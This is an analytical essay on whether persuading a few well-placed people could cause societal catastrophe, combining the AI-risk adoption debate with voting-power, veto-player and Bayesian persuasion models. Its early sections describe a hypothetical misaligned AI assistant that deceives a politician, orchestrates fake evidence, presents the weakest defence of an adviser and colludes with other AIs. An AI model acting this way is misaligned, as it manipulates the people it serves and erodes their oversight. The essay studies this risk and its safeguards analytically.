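# Whether persuading a few key individuals suffices for societal catastrophe

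## What is being claimed, and who disputes it?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an AI system could do great harm just by talking to people. One familiar worry is that a system could change the result of an election by sending voters millions of tailored messages. Another is that it could persuade a few presidents, generals or executives of AI companies. These people make decisions that bind or endanger millions, so a system that won over a few of them might not need to persuade the public.

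The claim is that a persuader can cause a catastrophe by swaying a small number of well-placed people, even if AI is not widely used and public opinion does not shift. The persuader might be a misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, or a person or government using AI as a tool.

The claim that persuading a few key individuals is enough for catastrophe does not depend on AI being able to sway large numbers of voters. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that AI is nowhere near skewing election results by mass persuasion. Even if he is right, AI might still persuade a minister who consults it every working day.

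### The terms, and a tree

In this debate, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. It includes lying but not bribery, threats or impersonation, although a real plotter would probably use those too.

A small example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a housing co-operative has 200 residents and an old oak in its courtyard. Felling the oak requires a majority vote of the five-member board and a permit signed by the town's tree officer. This requirement is the decision rule, which specifies whose agreement turns a proposal into a decision. Any three board members together with the tree officer form a decisive group, a set of people whose agreement is enough under the rule. The tree officer is a veto player because the oak can't be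 felled without the officer's signature. No single board member is a veto player, because the others can outvote them. The tree surgeon who fells the oak is an implementer, a person who must act for the decision to take effect.

Suppose a neighbour wants the oak gone and two board members already agree. The neighbour still has to persuade one more board member and the tree officer. Even if all the residents love the tree, under this rule their views affect the outcome only if they change the mind of a board member or the tree officer.

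### Four chances to stop a decision

So two people can be enough to get the decision made. Whether the oak comes down depends on what others do afterwards, and people have four separate chances to save it.

While the decision is being made, the board members and the tree officer can say no. What matters at this stage is how many more people the persuader still needs to form a decisive group.

Someone then has to pass the decision on. In the co-operative, the secretary writes to the tree surgeon and books a date. A secretary with doubts can stall, ask the board to confirm the decision, or tell the residents. In a government, aides and staff officers do this work. The persuader doesn't need to win them over if they forward orders without question, but if each would object to an order they doubted, a single sceptic may be enough to delay it, unless the leader can bypass that person.

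A decision needs people to carry it out. A tree surgeon can refuse a job, but the board that ordered it can hire another tree surgeon. Whether refusal can stop a decision depends on how many people the job needs and how easily those in charge can replace them. This is why some writers on AI-enabled coups worry about machines that take over the work of soldiers and officials.

The last step is keeping the decision in force. Once the oak is felled, nobody has to keep agreeing to it, but residents can ignore a ban on bicycles in the courtyard, and next year's board can repeal it. Likewise, mass death is irreversible, but a leader who abolishes elections needs officials and police to keep obeying for years.

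The number of people needed therefore differs at each stage. It also depends on whether we count only the people who are persuaded or everyone who takes part. Twenty people may carry out an order when only one of them was persuaded, because the other nineteen obey out of habit or law. The claim can be true even if a catastrophe needs many participants, as long as most of them would go along without being persuaded, but it fails if enough of them would refuse in time to prevent the catastrophe.

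### The worried position

The argument that a few users of AI matter more than the many comes from a dispute about how fast the technology will spread. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far more capable than any human. A separate essay published two weeks later argued that institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that this argument focuses on the wrong institutions, because "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive" actors and the cautious ones can lag without changing much.

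The group gives an example from medicine, where a hospital that buys software to predict sepsis holds meetings, signs a contract, hires specialists and trains its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion just opens ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so mostly without their hospitals' involvement.

In a section headed "Adoption By Key Actors", the group names the users its argument mostly depends on: the AI laboratories, the government ("especially politicians and staffers") and the military. Laboratories face little regulation and know their own tools, so little stops them from using a new model at once. On government, the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites April 2025 press reports that AI might have supplied the formula for President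 Trump's tariffs, since four popular models suggested much the same calculation when asked. The government denied this. On the military, the group cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

This argument is about adoption, and extending it to persuasion takes further steps. Even if the tariff story is true, it describes an official who wanted a formula and got one, with no persuader seeking that outcome. The list narrows the set of institutions that matter, but "the government" is more than a handful of people, and the list leaves open how many people inside each institution a persuader would have to win over.

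Cody Rushing's *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) supplies some of the missing steps with a hypothetical in which a busy politician's AI assistant tries to turn them against a longtime adviser. The assistant tells the politician that the adviser is undermining them. A chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report makes the adviser's past suggestions look bad, and constituents send angry letters about the issue the adviser said to leave alone. Most of this traces back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's defence, the assistant presents the weakest version of it. The politician has also learned to heed the assistant, because the last time they overruled it, their state paid $40 million for emergency repairs.

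The assistant in this story needs almost no salesmanship, because it has been right so often that trusting it is the sensible policy. Its lie looks like the other surprising things it said that turned out to be true. Rushing adds that politicians who check everything will lose ground to rivals who do not, and that the AI "only needs to succeed occasionally on specific decisions", while people have to stay alert all the time.

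Rushing is open about making strong assumptions. The AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, makes AI research a hundred times faster, and tries hard to deceive. Different AI systems may collude, and nobody has put safeguards in place. Rushing also limits the conclusion to "slightly crazy" beliefs, such as that the adviser is treacherous, and does not expect an AI to convince anyone that 1+1=3. Some of the constituents' letters in the story are synthetic, and inventing constituents is impersonation rather than persuasion.

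Other worried writers, mostly in online forums, argue that persuasion only slightly better than the best human level would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They point out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon won control of states with human abilities, and argue that an AI system could cultivate several ambitious people at once and support whichever of them made progress. It could also wait for an opportunity, as Lenin did for years until a war created one.

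These examples fit the claim less well than they seem to, because each of those men needed many followers. An AI that had won over a future Lenin would still have most of the work left to do. The post *Levels of superpersuasion* raises the related doubt that famous persuaders owed much of their influence to circumstance. Its example of Rasputin is close to the claim, since he had to win over only two people, the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia. They were unusually open to him because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son and the Tsarina was foreign-born and isolated. Other people at court then saw what was happening and murdered him.

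### The sceptical position

The AI Futures Project was answering Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that AI will be transformative, but over decades, like electricity and the internet. They distinguish four steps: inventing a method, building products, a person or firm deciding to use a product, and the wider social process by which use spreads. Each step has its own speed limit, so AI's abilities can jump suddenly without people suddenly letting it do more.

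They think the limits are tightest in high-stakes uses. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, in fields such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a more complex tool, a sepsis predictor from the company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet made the diagnosis. Failures like this make institutions careful, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require them to be.

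Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with grave decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones. They expect existing controls, from financial checks to safety rules, to catch much of what goes wrong after that. If this pattern holds for presidents and generals, an AI persuader would never get access to them. But Rushing's story begins with an assistant that has already passed this kind of probation, and its influence comes from the same track record that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor. They regard systems that behave well until they hold power as an engineering problem for developers to tackle before release and throughout use. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interest.

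Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They favour protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and several regulators instead of one. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that creates single points of failure. This puts them closer to the worried camp than the tone of the dispute suggests, since a decision that rests with very few people is also a single point of failure, and spreading authority raises the number of people a persuader must win over. Their essay excludes military AI, which matters for the claim because the military is one of the AI Futures Project's three key actors.

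A commenter on Rushing's post makes a different sceptical argument, that politicians already depend on technical advisers who are often biased, both by their political leanings and by a tendency to exaggerate the threats their own field studies. These advisers have real influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, yet democracies have survived. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless events become so confusing that leaders have to defer to them entirely, and asks what catastrophe an AI could talk people into that human advisers would not have brought about anyway.

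Rushing replied that a human adviser could rarely reach many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still mostly judged for themselves whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. An AI system would be both adviser and executive assistant, summarising the documents and conversations through which a politician might otherwise have detected its deception. Rushing gave a weaker answer when asked for a concrete catastrophe, suggesting that many small decisions might add up to one, or that a leader might dismiss the most important advisers. The commenter answered that the problem should then be called something else, because leaders would be deferring to the AI for its competence, and its skill at persuasion would matter little.

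The historical comparison is good but ambiguous. Democracies may have survived bad advice because advisers are weak persuaders, or because leaders who accepted the advice still needed a legislature, a court or a civil service to cooperate. If the second explanation is right, the historical record is little reassurance about decisions that one person can make alone.

### Where they disagree about the facts

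The two camps agree on some points. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), three members of the AI Futures Project agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share human aims, and that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. This agreement does not cover a leader whom an AI has persuaded. A president who signs whatever an AI recommends still has formal control, so a government could follow the rule against autonomous control while its leader believed everything the AI said.

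The camps interpret current AI use differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, counters figures like the 76% for doctors with an American Medical Association survey. In that survey, many of the doctors who used AI used it for chores such as transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 51% figure for government employees is open to the same doubt, because how often officials use a chatbot doesn't show whether they let it decide anything. The camps also disagree about whether the obstacles that slowed adoption in hospitals will slow the most eager adopters, and about whether AI can become much more persuasive than people.

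These disputes stem from a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expects this process to produce systems that can overcome obstacles such as slow bureaucracies on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are external to the AI systems, so a better design cannot remove them. They concede, however, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement occurs.

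The last disagreement is about the people around the leader. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on overlapping controls, which work when the people operating them judge independently. Rushing, however, expects the chief of staff, the think tank and the politician to be consulting the same AI.

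## How many people must be won over under a given decision rule?

In the housing co-operative, three board members and the tree officer form a minimal decisive group (voting theorists say "minimal winning coalition"), which means that if any one of the four changes their mind, the other three can't decide anything. The co-operative has ten such groups, because there are ten ways to pick three board members out of five. The neighbour who wants the tree gone can choose whichever three board members look easiest to convince, but must also convince the tree officer, who is in all ten groups.

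Stopping the felling takes fewer people. The tree officer's veto is enough, and so is the refusal of any three board members, because the two who remain aren't a majority. In general, a group can block a decision if everybody outside it, acting together, couldn't make that decision (*The topology of simple games*, 2025).

When all votes count equally, raising the number of votes needed to act lowers the number needed to block. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, five members can act and five can block. If action requires seven votes, three members can block it, and if it requires all nine, one member can. In general, when a decision requires k votes out of n, any n − k + 1 members can block it.

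The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring the two powers separately. *Voting Power* (2012) explains that the power to initiate is the chance that a member can make a losing group win by joining it, and the power to prevent is the chance that a member can make a winning group lose by leaving it. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) applies both measures to decisions that needed 180 of the parliament's 300 votes. New Democracy, the largest party, scored 0.58 for initiating and 1 for preventing, so nothing could pass without it. Golden Dawn, a far-right party too isolated to join any majority, still had some power to prevent, because its refusal made 180 votes harder to reach.

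All this matters when inaction would cause the catastrophe. If nine ministers must agree unanimously to close a laboratory before a dangerous pathogen escapes, someone who wants it to stay open needs to persuade only one of them. Coleman (1968) made this point about smaller harms in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, attributing the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution to the community's weak power to act. A legislature that has to find the votes to end a leader's emergency powers is in a similar position. Vetoes protect a society from rash decisions but expose it to obstruction, so whether they help depends on which would cause the harm.

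### A statute and a Security Council resolution

If every seat is full and everyone votes, an ordinary US bill needs the votes of 218 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives. In the Senate, a simple majority can pass it, but opponents can keep the debate going (a filibuster) until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. With the president's agreement, that makes a decisive group of 279 people. Congress can also override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

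Far fewer people can stop a bill than are needed to pass one. Forty-one senators can keep a filibuster alive. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) gives the number as 40, but that would leave 60 senators, enough to end the filibuster. A president who vetoes the bill needs 34 senators to prevent an override, so the smallest blocking group has 35 people.

The United Nations Security Council has 15 members, and a substantive resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) shows that, leaving abstentions aside, a weighted vote without vetoes gives the same results. Each permanent member gets seven votes, each of the other ten gets one, and a resolution needs 39. The five permanent members and any four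 others have 39 votes together, but if one permanent member is opposed, the other 14 members have only 38.

The smallest groups that can guarantee a UN Security Council resolution passes consist of the five permanent members and any four of the ten non-permanent members, so there are 210 such groups. Any one of the permanent members can block a resolution, as can any seven of the non-permanent members. How many people must be persuaded to secure the nine votes depends on who in each capital decides how the ambassador votes.

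A rule change can raise the number of people needed to block a decision without lowering the number needed to pass one. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) compares two changes to the Council's rule. Requiring only four of the five permanent members to agree would lower the paper's index of concentrated power from 0.0815 to 0.0750. Adding a sixth permanent member while still requiring five to agree would lower it to 0.0712. Under either change, a persuader would need two permanent members instead of one to block a resolution. With six permanent members, passing a resolution would still take nine votes.

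### Who wants what

These counts don't reflect how much the members' preferences differ. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, accounted for preferences with the theory of veto players, which compares political systems by how easily they can depart from the status quo. In its simplest form, each veto player has an ideal policy and accepts any proposal that is closer to that ideal than the status quo is.

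Say a tax stands at 20% and Ana and Ben must both agree to change it. Ana wants 30%, so she would accept anything between 20% and 40%. Ben wants 24% and would accept nothing above 28%, so they can agree on any rate between 20% and 28%. If Dora, who wants 18%, also has a veto, the tax stays at 20%, because she would accept only a cut and the others would accept only a rise. An extra veto player can shrink the range of possible changes but can't widen it, and the range tends to shrink more when the veto players are further apart.

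Sometimes an extra veto player makes no difference. If the third person is Carl, who wants 27%, he would accept anything up to 34%, which covers everything Ana and Ben could agree on. Tsebelis says that Ana and Ben "absorb" him. Along a single scale like this one, only the two most extreme veto players matter. Tsebelis gives the example of the French president, whose signature on government decrees is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. A veto player also matters less if the others can choose a different procedure. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, but the majority then put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto.

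Absorption holds only while everyone's preferences stay fixed, and a persuader can change them. If an AI adviser convinces Ana and Ben that the tax should fall to 10%, Carl, who still wants 27%, becomes the only obstacle. Officials who seem redundant because they normally agree with their leader may therefore be a check on a persuader who has convinced only the leader. Carl is a much weaker check if he takes advice from the same AI.

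The theory also shows what a persuader can gain by swaying one person when several must agree. If Ana drafts the proposal and Ben can only accept or reject it, she will propose a rate just under 28%, whereas Ben would propose 24% if he were the drafter. Someone who sways the drafter can therefore move the result anywhere within the range the others already accept, without talking to them. The others would usually reject a catastrophic proposal, unless they failed to foresee its consequences.

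Tsebelis argues that fewer vetoes make change easier, citing the European Union among other evidence. For years, any member government could in practice block a law. In 1987 the member states agreed to decide many matters by a qualified majority, a set share of the votes larger than half. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

Broader tests have given mixed results. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used more than 1,000 country reports to count about 5,600 important reforms of welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over roughly 20 years. They treated every party in government as a veto player and used election manifestos to measure the distance between the most extreme parties. Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms.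 But among majority governments that would have lost their majority if any one party had left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance went from its smallest to its largest.

Angelova and colleagues suggest that the theory counted the wrong parties in the other governments. A coalition with votes to spare can ignore one of its members, and a minority government needs help from opposition parties, which the theory left out. Tsebelis's own earlier test, *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, covered 75 labour laws in 15 countries. When it analysed each type of government separately, it also found a statistically significant effect only in governments with no spare parties. An estimate of how many people a persuader needs should therefore count those whose refusal would stop the decision, and being in the government is weak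 evidence that someone's refusal would. The reforms were ordinary policy, though, and a cabinet might treat a proposal that could kill millions differently. Angelova and colleagues also found about a quarter more reforms in recession years, so proposals that would normally be blocked may pass in a crisis.

### The shortfall

A persuader's chance of success depends heavily on the decision rule. For example, if a persuader has a 20% chance of winning over any given person, and each person decides independently, the chance of success is 20% when one person has sole authority. It falls to about 2% when the decision needs five members of a committee of nine, and to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) when three successive veto players must all approve.

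A persuader who wants to block action needs only one of the three veto players to refuse. If each has an independent 20% chance of being persuaded, the chance that at least one agrees to refuse is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Under the same rule, a persuader who wants action has less than a 1% chance of success.

The committee figure assumes that the persuader starts with no supporters, which is rarely true of a proposal that anyone is seriously considering. What matters is the shortfall, the number of further people the persuader has to win over given those who already agree. With the same 20% chance per person, the committee of nine looks like this:

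| Members who already agree | Still needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 6% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 67% |

The number of votes a persuader still needs matters more than the size of the body. With four members already in favour, the committee is much easier to sway than a sole decision-maker, because the persuader has five chances to find one more vote. A larger body can even be easier to sway than a smaller one. In an assembly of 101 members with 50 in favour and 51 opposed, the persuader needs to win over only one opponent, and on these assumptions is almost certain to succeed. Likewise, requiring 279 people to agree to a US statute gives little protection if 278 of them already want it.

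The weak point in this calculation is the 20%, because people who still hold out after four colleagues have agreed are probably harder to persuade than the average member. If the chance with each of the remaining five is only 5%, the persuader's overall chance drops from 67% to about 23%. Some people will never agree, which has the same effect as a stricter rule. In Tsebelis's example, a parliament has six equal parties and one opposes every bill, so a proposal that needs four of the six must win four of the other five. In the committee of nine, three members who can't be persuaded would cut the chance of finding five votes from 2% to less than 0.2%.

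The other big assumption is that members decide independently. If all nine respond to the same argument in the same way, it convinces either all of them or none, and the persuader's chance of winning over the committee is 20%, the same as with one person. The chance is also 20% with three veto players who judge alike. Even a one-in-ten chance that the committee members will all move together nearly doubles the persuader's chance of success, from 2% to almost 4%.

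Correlated judgement helps a persuader who needs many more votes but hurts one who needs only one. When four members already agree, the persuader has a 67% chance of success if the five opponents judge independently, but only a 20% chance if they all think alike. A divided committee is therefore safest from this kind of persuasion if the holdouts have the same good reasons for saying no, whereas a unanimously opposed committee is safest if its members judge separately.

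### Why a bare majority may be too few

The calculations so far count only the minimum number of votes the persuader needs. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed in *Buying Supermajorities* that a vote buyer should often buy more than the minimum, and that doing so can be cheaper. In their model, one buyer makes offers to legislators in order to change a policy. A rival who prefers the status quo then gets a last chance to buy some of them back.

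Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, use an example in which two buyers compete for the votes of seven legislators who barely care about the issue, and the second buyer will spend at most 12 units. If the first buyer pays only four legislators, the rival has to win back just one, so each of the four must receive 13 units, for a total of 52. If the first buyer pays five, the rival must win back two, and the total falls to 34. If the first buyer pays all seven, the rival must win back four. The first buyer can then pay three legislators 3 units each and four legislators 4 units each, a total of 25, because any four of them would cost the rival at least 13.

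The saving disappears if legislators strongly dislike the proposal. When each of them needs almost 20 units to become indifferent, every extra supporter is expensive, and buying a bare majority of four is cheapest again. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in the original condition for bare majorities. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired their result by adding an assumption.

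Fehrler and Schneider tested the model on students in Zurich, who played the two buyers while a computer cast the legislators' votes. In the case where paying all seven legislators is optimal under the theory, that was the most common choice, and the average number paid was 5.6. In a case where paying four is optimal, the average was 4.9. The theory's predictions were less accurate when both buyers had to make offers at the same time.

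*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* finds that bribing more members than needed can be cheaper, even when no rival is buying votes. In its example, a buyer needs two votes out of three. If only two members receive offers, each knows that the proposal fails without their vote and can hold out for the full price. If all three receive offers, none can be sure that their vote is decisive, so they will accept less.

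Spare supporters are also valuable in persuasion when someone else can still change their minds. Suppose a persuader has won over exactly five of the nine committee members, and each has an independent 20% chance of withdrawing support before the vote. The chance that all five remain is only 33%. With six supporters, the chance that at least five remain is 66%, and with seven it is 85%. A persuader would therefore want more people than the rule requires if critics can answer back or the decision has to survive several votes.

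The prices in the vote-buying model don't apply to persuasion. A buyer who pays one legislator has less left for the next, but an AI system can put the same argument to a hundred people at almost no extra cost. In the model, a legislator votes for whoever makes the better offer, while someone who has come to believe an argument may turn down a better offer and may start convincing colleagues without being paid. Fehrler and Schneider set aside lobbying by information as a separate subject. Approaching more people also carries a risk, because each one might spot a false claim and warn the others.

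The need for spare supporters also depends on whether the opponent has time to respond. A persuader who gets an irreversible order carried out within minutes needs no spare supporters, because nobody has time to change their mind.

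## Are committees harder to persuade than individuals?

So far we have treated the nine committee members as separate targets, each with their own chance of giving in. Real members also take cues from one another. If a cautious colleague has read a proposal and supports it, the others may support it without reading it, so a persuader can use one member to convince the rest.

### One member convinces another

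In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) worked out when this helps the persuader. In their model, the persuader has a report that would show each reader whether the proposal is good for them. If the proposal passes, each member who benefits gains G and each member who doesn't loses L. If it is rejected, everyone gets zero. Reading the report takes time and effort, which counts as a loss of c for each member who reads it. At the start, nobody knows who would benefit, but everyone knows the chances.

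Someone deciding alone has a chance p of gaining G from a proposal and otherwise loses L. Approving it without reading the report is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least L/(G + L). If reading takes effort equivalent to c, reading the report and approving only if it is favourable is worth pG − c on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is at least c/G. Reading avoids an average loss of (1 − p)L, which is less than c when p is above 1 − c/L, so someone with a p that high doesn't read the report. With G = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.2, the three thresholds are two thirds, 0.2 and 0.9, respectively.

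| Chance of benefiting | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Rejects | Rejects without reading it |
| 0.2 to 0.67 | Rejects | Reads it, then decides |
| 0.67 to 0.9 | Approves | Reads it, then decides |
| Above 0.9 | Approves | Approves without reading it |

The persuader chooses who gets the report, which Caillaud and Tirole call selective communication. Someone with a 0.8 chance of benefiting will approve without reading the report, but might find a reason to refuse if they read it. Someone with a 0.5 chance will refuse unless they can read it, so the persuader hands it over and succeeds half the time.

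Suppose two ministers, Priya and Tom, must both approve. Priya has a 0.6 chance of benefiting, Tom has a 0.5 chance, and the chance that both benefit is 0.45. Neither would approve without more information. The persuader gives the report only to Priya, who approves if it shows that she benefits. Tom knows this, so her approval raises his estimate of his own chance of benefiting to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. That is above the two thirds he needs, so he approves without reading the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

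The proposal passes with probability 0.6. If Tom had decided alone, he would have read the report and approved with probability 0.5, so giving Priya a veto as well helps the persuader. Tom would never have approved a proposal that harmed him if he were deciding alone, but now he does so with probability 0.15 (0.6 − 0.45).

The cascade works because the ministers' interests overlap. If they were independent, Tom would learn nothing from Priya's approval, both would have to read the report, and the proposal would pass with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An extra veto can matter even more when the first person is too pessimistic to read the report. If Tom's chance of benefiting were 0.15 and he decided alone, he would reject every proposal. If a second minister had a 0.22 chance of benefiting and always benefited when Tom did, that minister's approval would raise Tom's estimate to 0.68, and the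 proposal would pass 22% of the time.

The best person to approach is often someone between the keenest member and the most reluctant. Suppose five ministers must all agree to a proposal, their chances of benefiting from it are 0.95, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and anything that benefits one of them also benefits everyone who started out more favourable. Approval from the minister at 0.8 would raise the most reluctant minister's estimate only to 0.5, while approval from the minister at 0.5 would raise it to 0.8, which is enough to win agreement. The persuader therefore gives the report only to the minister at 0.5, and all five approve with probability 0.5. Approval from the minister at 0.95 would not persuade the others, because everyone knows that minister would approve without reading the report.

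The persuader can do better still by keeping members unsure who has read the report. If Priya and Tom each had a 0.5 chance of benefiting, and the chance that both would benefit was 0.4, an ordinary cascade would succeed half the time. But the persuader could secretly ask neither of them to read the report one time in six, and otherwise ask one of them at random. A member asked to approve without reading it would still think it likely enough that the other had checked it to approve, and the success rate would rise to about 58%. This trick fails if they talk before voting.

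These results show that counting vetoes can overstate how much protection a committee provides, but they are less alarming for catastrophes than for ordinary projects. The report in the model is truthful, and a catastrophe would usually harm Priya as well as Tom, so she would learn of the harm from the report and refuse. The danger is greatest when members are already favourable enough to approve a project without reading the report.

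### When the persuader designs the test

Most later models give the persuader more freedom, letting them design a test of the proposal instead of handing over a complete report. The persuader announces how the test works and can't falsify the result. The members then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

*Information design for weighted voting* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) describes a chief executive who wants shareholders to approve buying a start-up. The shareholders think there is a one-in-three chance that the purchase would be profitable, and they will approve it if that chance reaches one half. If one shareholder controls the vote, the best test for the chief executive passes every profitable purchase and half of the unprofitable ones. A pass then means a 50% chance of profit, just enough for approval, so the purchase goes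 ahead with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Suppose instead that there are five shareholders, one with three votes and four with one vote each, and that four votes are enough to approve the purchase. The chief executive now sends each of them a private message. If the purchase is profitable, all five receive good news. If it is unprofitable, then in seven eighths of cases the chief executive sends good news to just enough shareholders to win, either the large one and one small one or all four small ones. Each shareholder receives false good news in only half of the unprofitable cases, so good news is still just convincing enough to make them vote yes. The overall chance of approval rises to 11/12.

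If one small shareholder sells to another, leaving 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes, the chance falls slightly, to 8/9. If the small shareholder sells to the large one instead, the large shareholder has four votes and sole control, and the chance returns to 2/3. In this example, a single decision-maker is the hardest to persuade.

These shareholders take their own message at face value and don't ask what the others were told. For voters like these, Kerman and Tenev prove that private messages work better than public ones unless a voter has a veto. A lobbyist at the UN Security Council would therefore gain nothing from private messages on substantive resolutions, but could gain from them on procedural votes, where nobody has a veto.

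More careful voters would reason that their vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and would consider what such a split implies about the evidence. Chan, Li and Wang (2015) show in *Discriminatory Persuasion* that private messages can still help a persuader against such voters. Take three voters who agree on what a good proposal is but differ in caution, so that a bad one harms them two, four or eight times as much as a good one would benefit them. The proposal needs two votes to pass and is equally likely to be good or bad. With a public test, the persuader targets the two least cautious voters and gets 25% of bad proposals through. Convincing the second voter takes stronger evidence than the first one needs. With private messages, the persuader can use that surplus to win the third voter's support some of the time, and 30% of bad proposals pass.

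The gain disappears if the vote must be unanimous or if the voters can freely compare messages. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the model, assumes that voting for the proposal has a personal downside, as it might for a politician who has to defend the vote. Private messages again make adoption more likely, but the persuader can't be certain of success unless at least one voter, deciding alone, would have voted for the proposal without any persuasion.

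Public evidence can also get a harmful proposal through a majority vote when members want different things. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) describes three voters and three equally likely states of the world. In each state, the proposal gives one voter 1.1 and takes 1 from each of the other two. With no information, every voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. With full information, the two losers vote no. But a politician can design a public test that rules out one of the two false states and reveals nothing else. The voter who would have gained in that state votes no, while the other two now have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes. The proposal always passes, and all three voters are worse off on average.

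One of these voters deciding alone would be harder to persuade. The best test would get approval only 70% of the time, because the voter would approve only if the proposal had at least a 1/2.1 chance of being good for them. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal would never pass, because the three payoffs always add up to a loss, so no evidence could make all three voters expect a gain.

Unanimity also serves voters well in other models. Alonso and Câmara prove that every voter prefers it to any other threshold if all voters rank the possible states in the same order and would agree on the decision once they knew the truth. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) finds that the most demanding members set the standard under unanimity. If the proposal is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, the persuader does exactly as well as if the most demanding member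 were deciding alone.

Under any weaker rule, a persuader who can base each member's evidence on every member's circumstances can be virtually certain of approval. The persuader almost always recommends approval to more members than the rule requires, so a single vote rarely matters. When one does, the persuader makes sure that the proposal is usually good for the members asked to approve it. A careful member who thinks only about those cases will therefore follow the recommendation. Approval is no longer certain if each member sees evidence only about their own circumstances.

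Bardhi and Guo also explain that an extra veto helped the persuader with Priya and Tom because reading takes effort. If the persuader could design any test for Tom, and it took Tom no effort, the persuader could get his approval 75% of the time, and adding Priya's veto could never improve on that. Extra vetoes therefore help a persuader mainly when members are busy and rely on each other to check. This is common in government, where few ministers read everything they approve.

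### Rule by the most demanding member

*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) compares every possible voting rule. A committee must decide whether to enact a policy that is either good or bad for all its members, who differ in how sure they want to be that it is good before enacting it. A lobbyist who wants the policy enacted whether it is good or bad runs a public test at no cost. Each member can then investigate further at their own expense before voting.

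Akkar proves that the committee can't do better than to let its most demanding member, the one who would want the most certainty before enacting the policy, decide alone. Every other rule is at least as likely to enact a bad policy and at least as likely to block a good one, and it saves the members no effort.

Suppose the policy has an even chance of being good and the most demanding member wants to be 80% sure that it is. The lobbyist's best test passes every good policy, since the lobbyist has no reason to fail one, and a quarter of the bad ones. A pass then means an 80% chance that the policy is good, so the member is satisfied and doesn't investigate.

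If the whole committee decides under some other rule, the lobbyist can still run the same test. If the strictest member is satisfied at 80%, so is everyone else, and the policy passes just as often as before. The lobbyist will switch to another test only if it gets the policy enacted more often. Since all the good policies were already passing, any extra ones must be bad.

This counts against the view that sole authority is dangerous in itself, but the result depends on who has the authority. If a member who required only 60% certainty decided alone, the lobbyist could get two thirds of bad policies through. Countries don't choose presidents for being the hardest person in government to convince, and a persuader who can choose among several leaders will look for the one who is easiest to convince.

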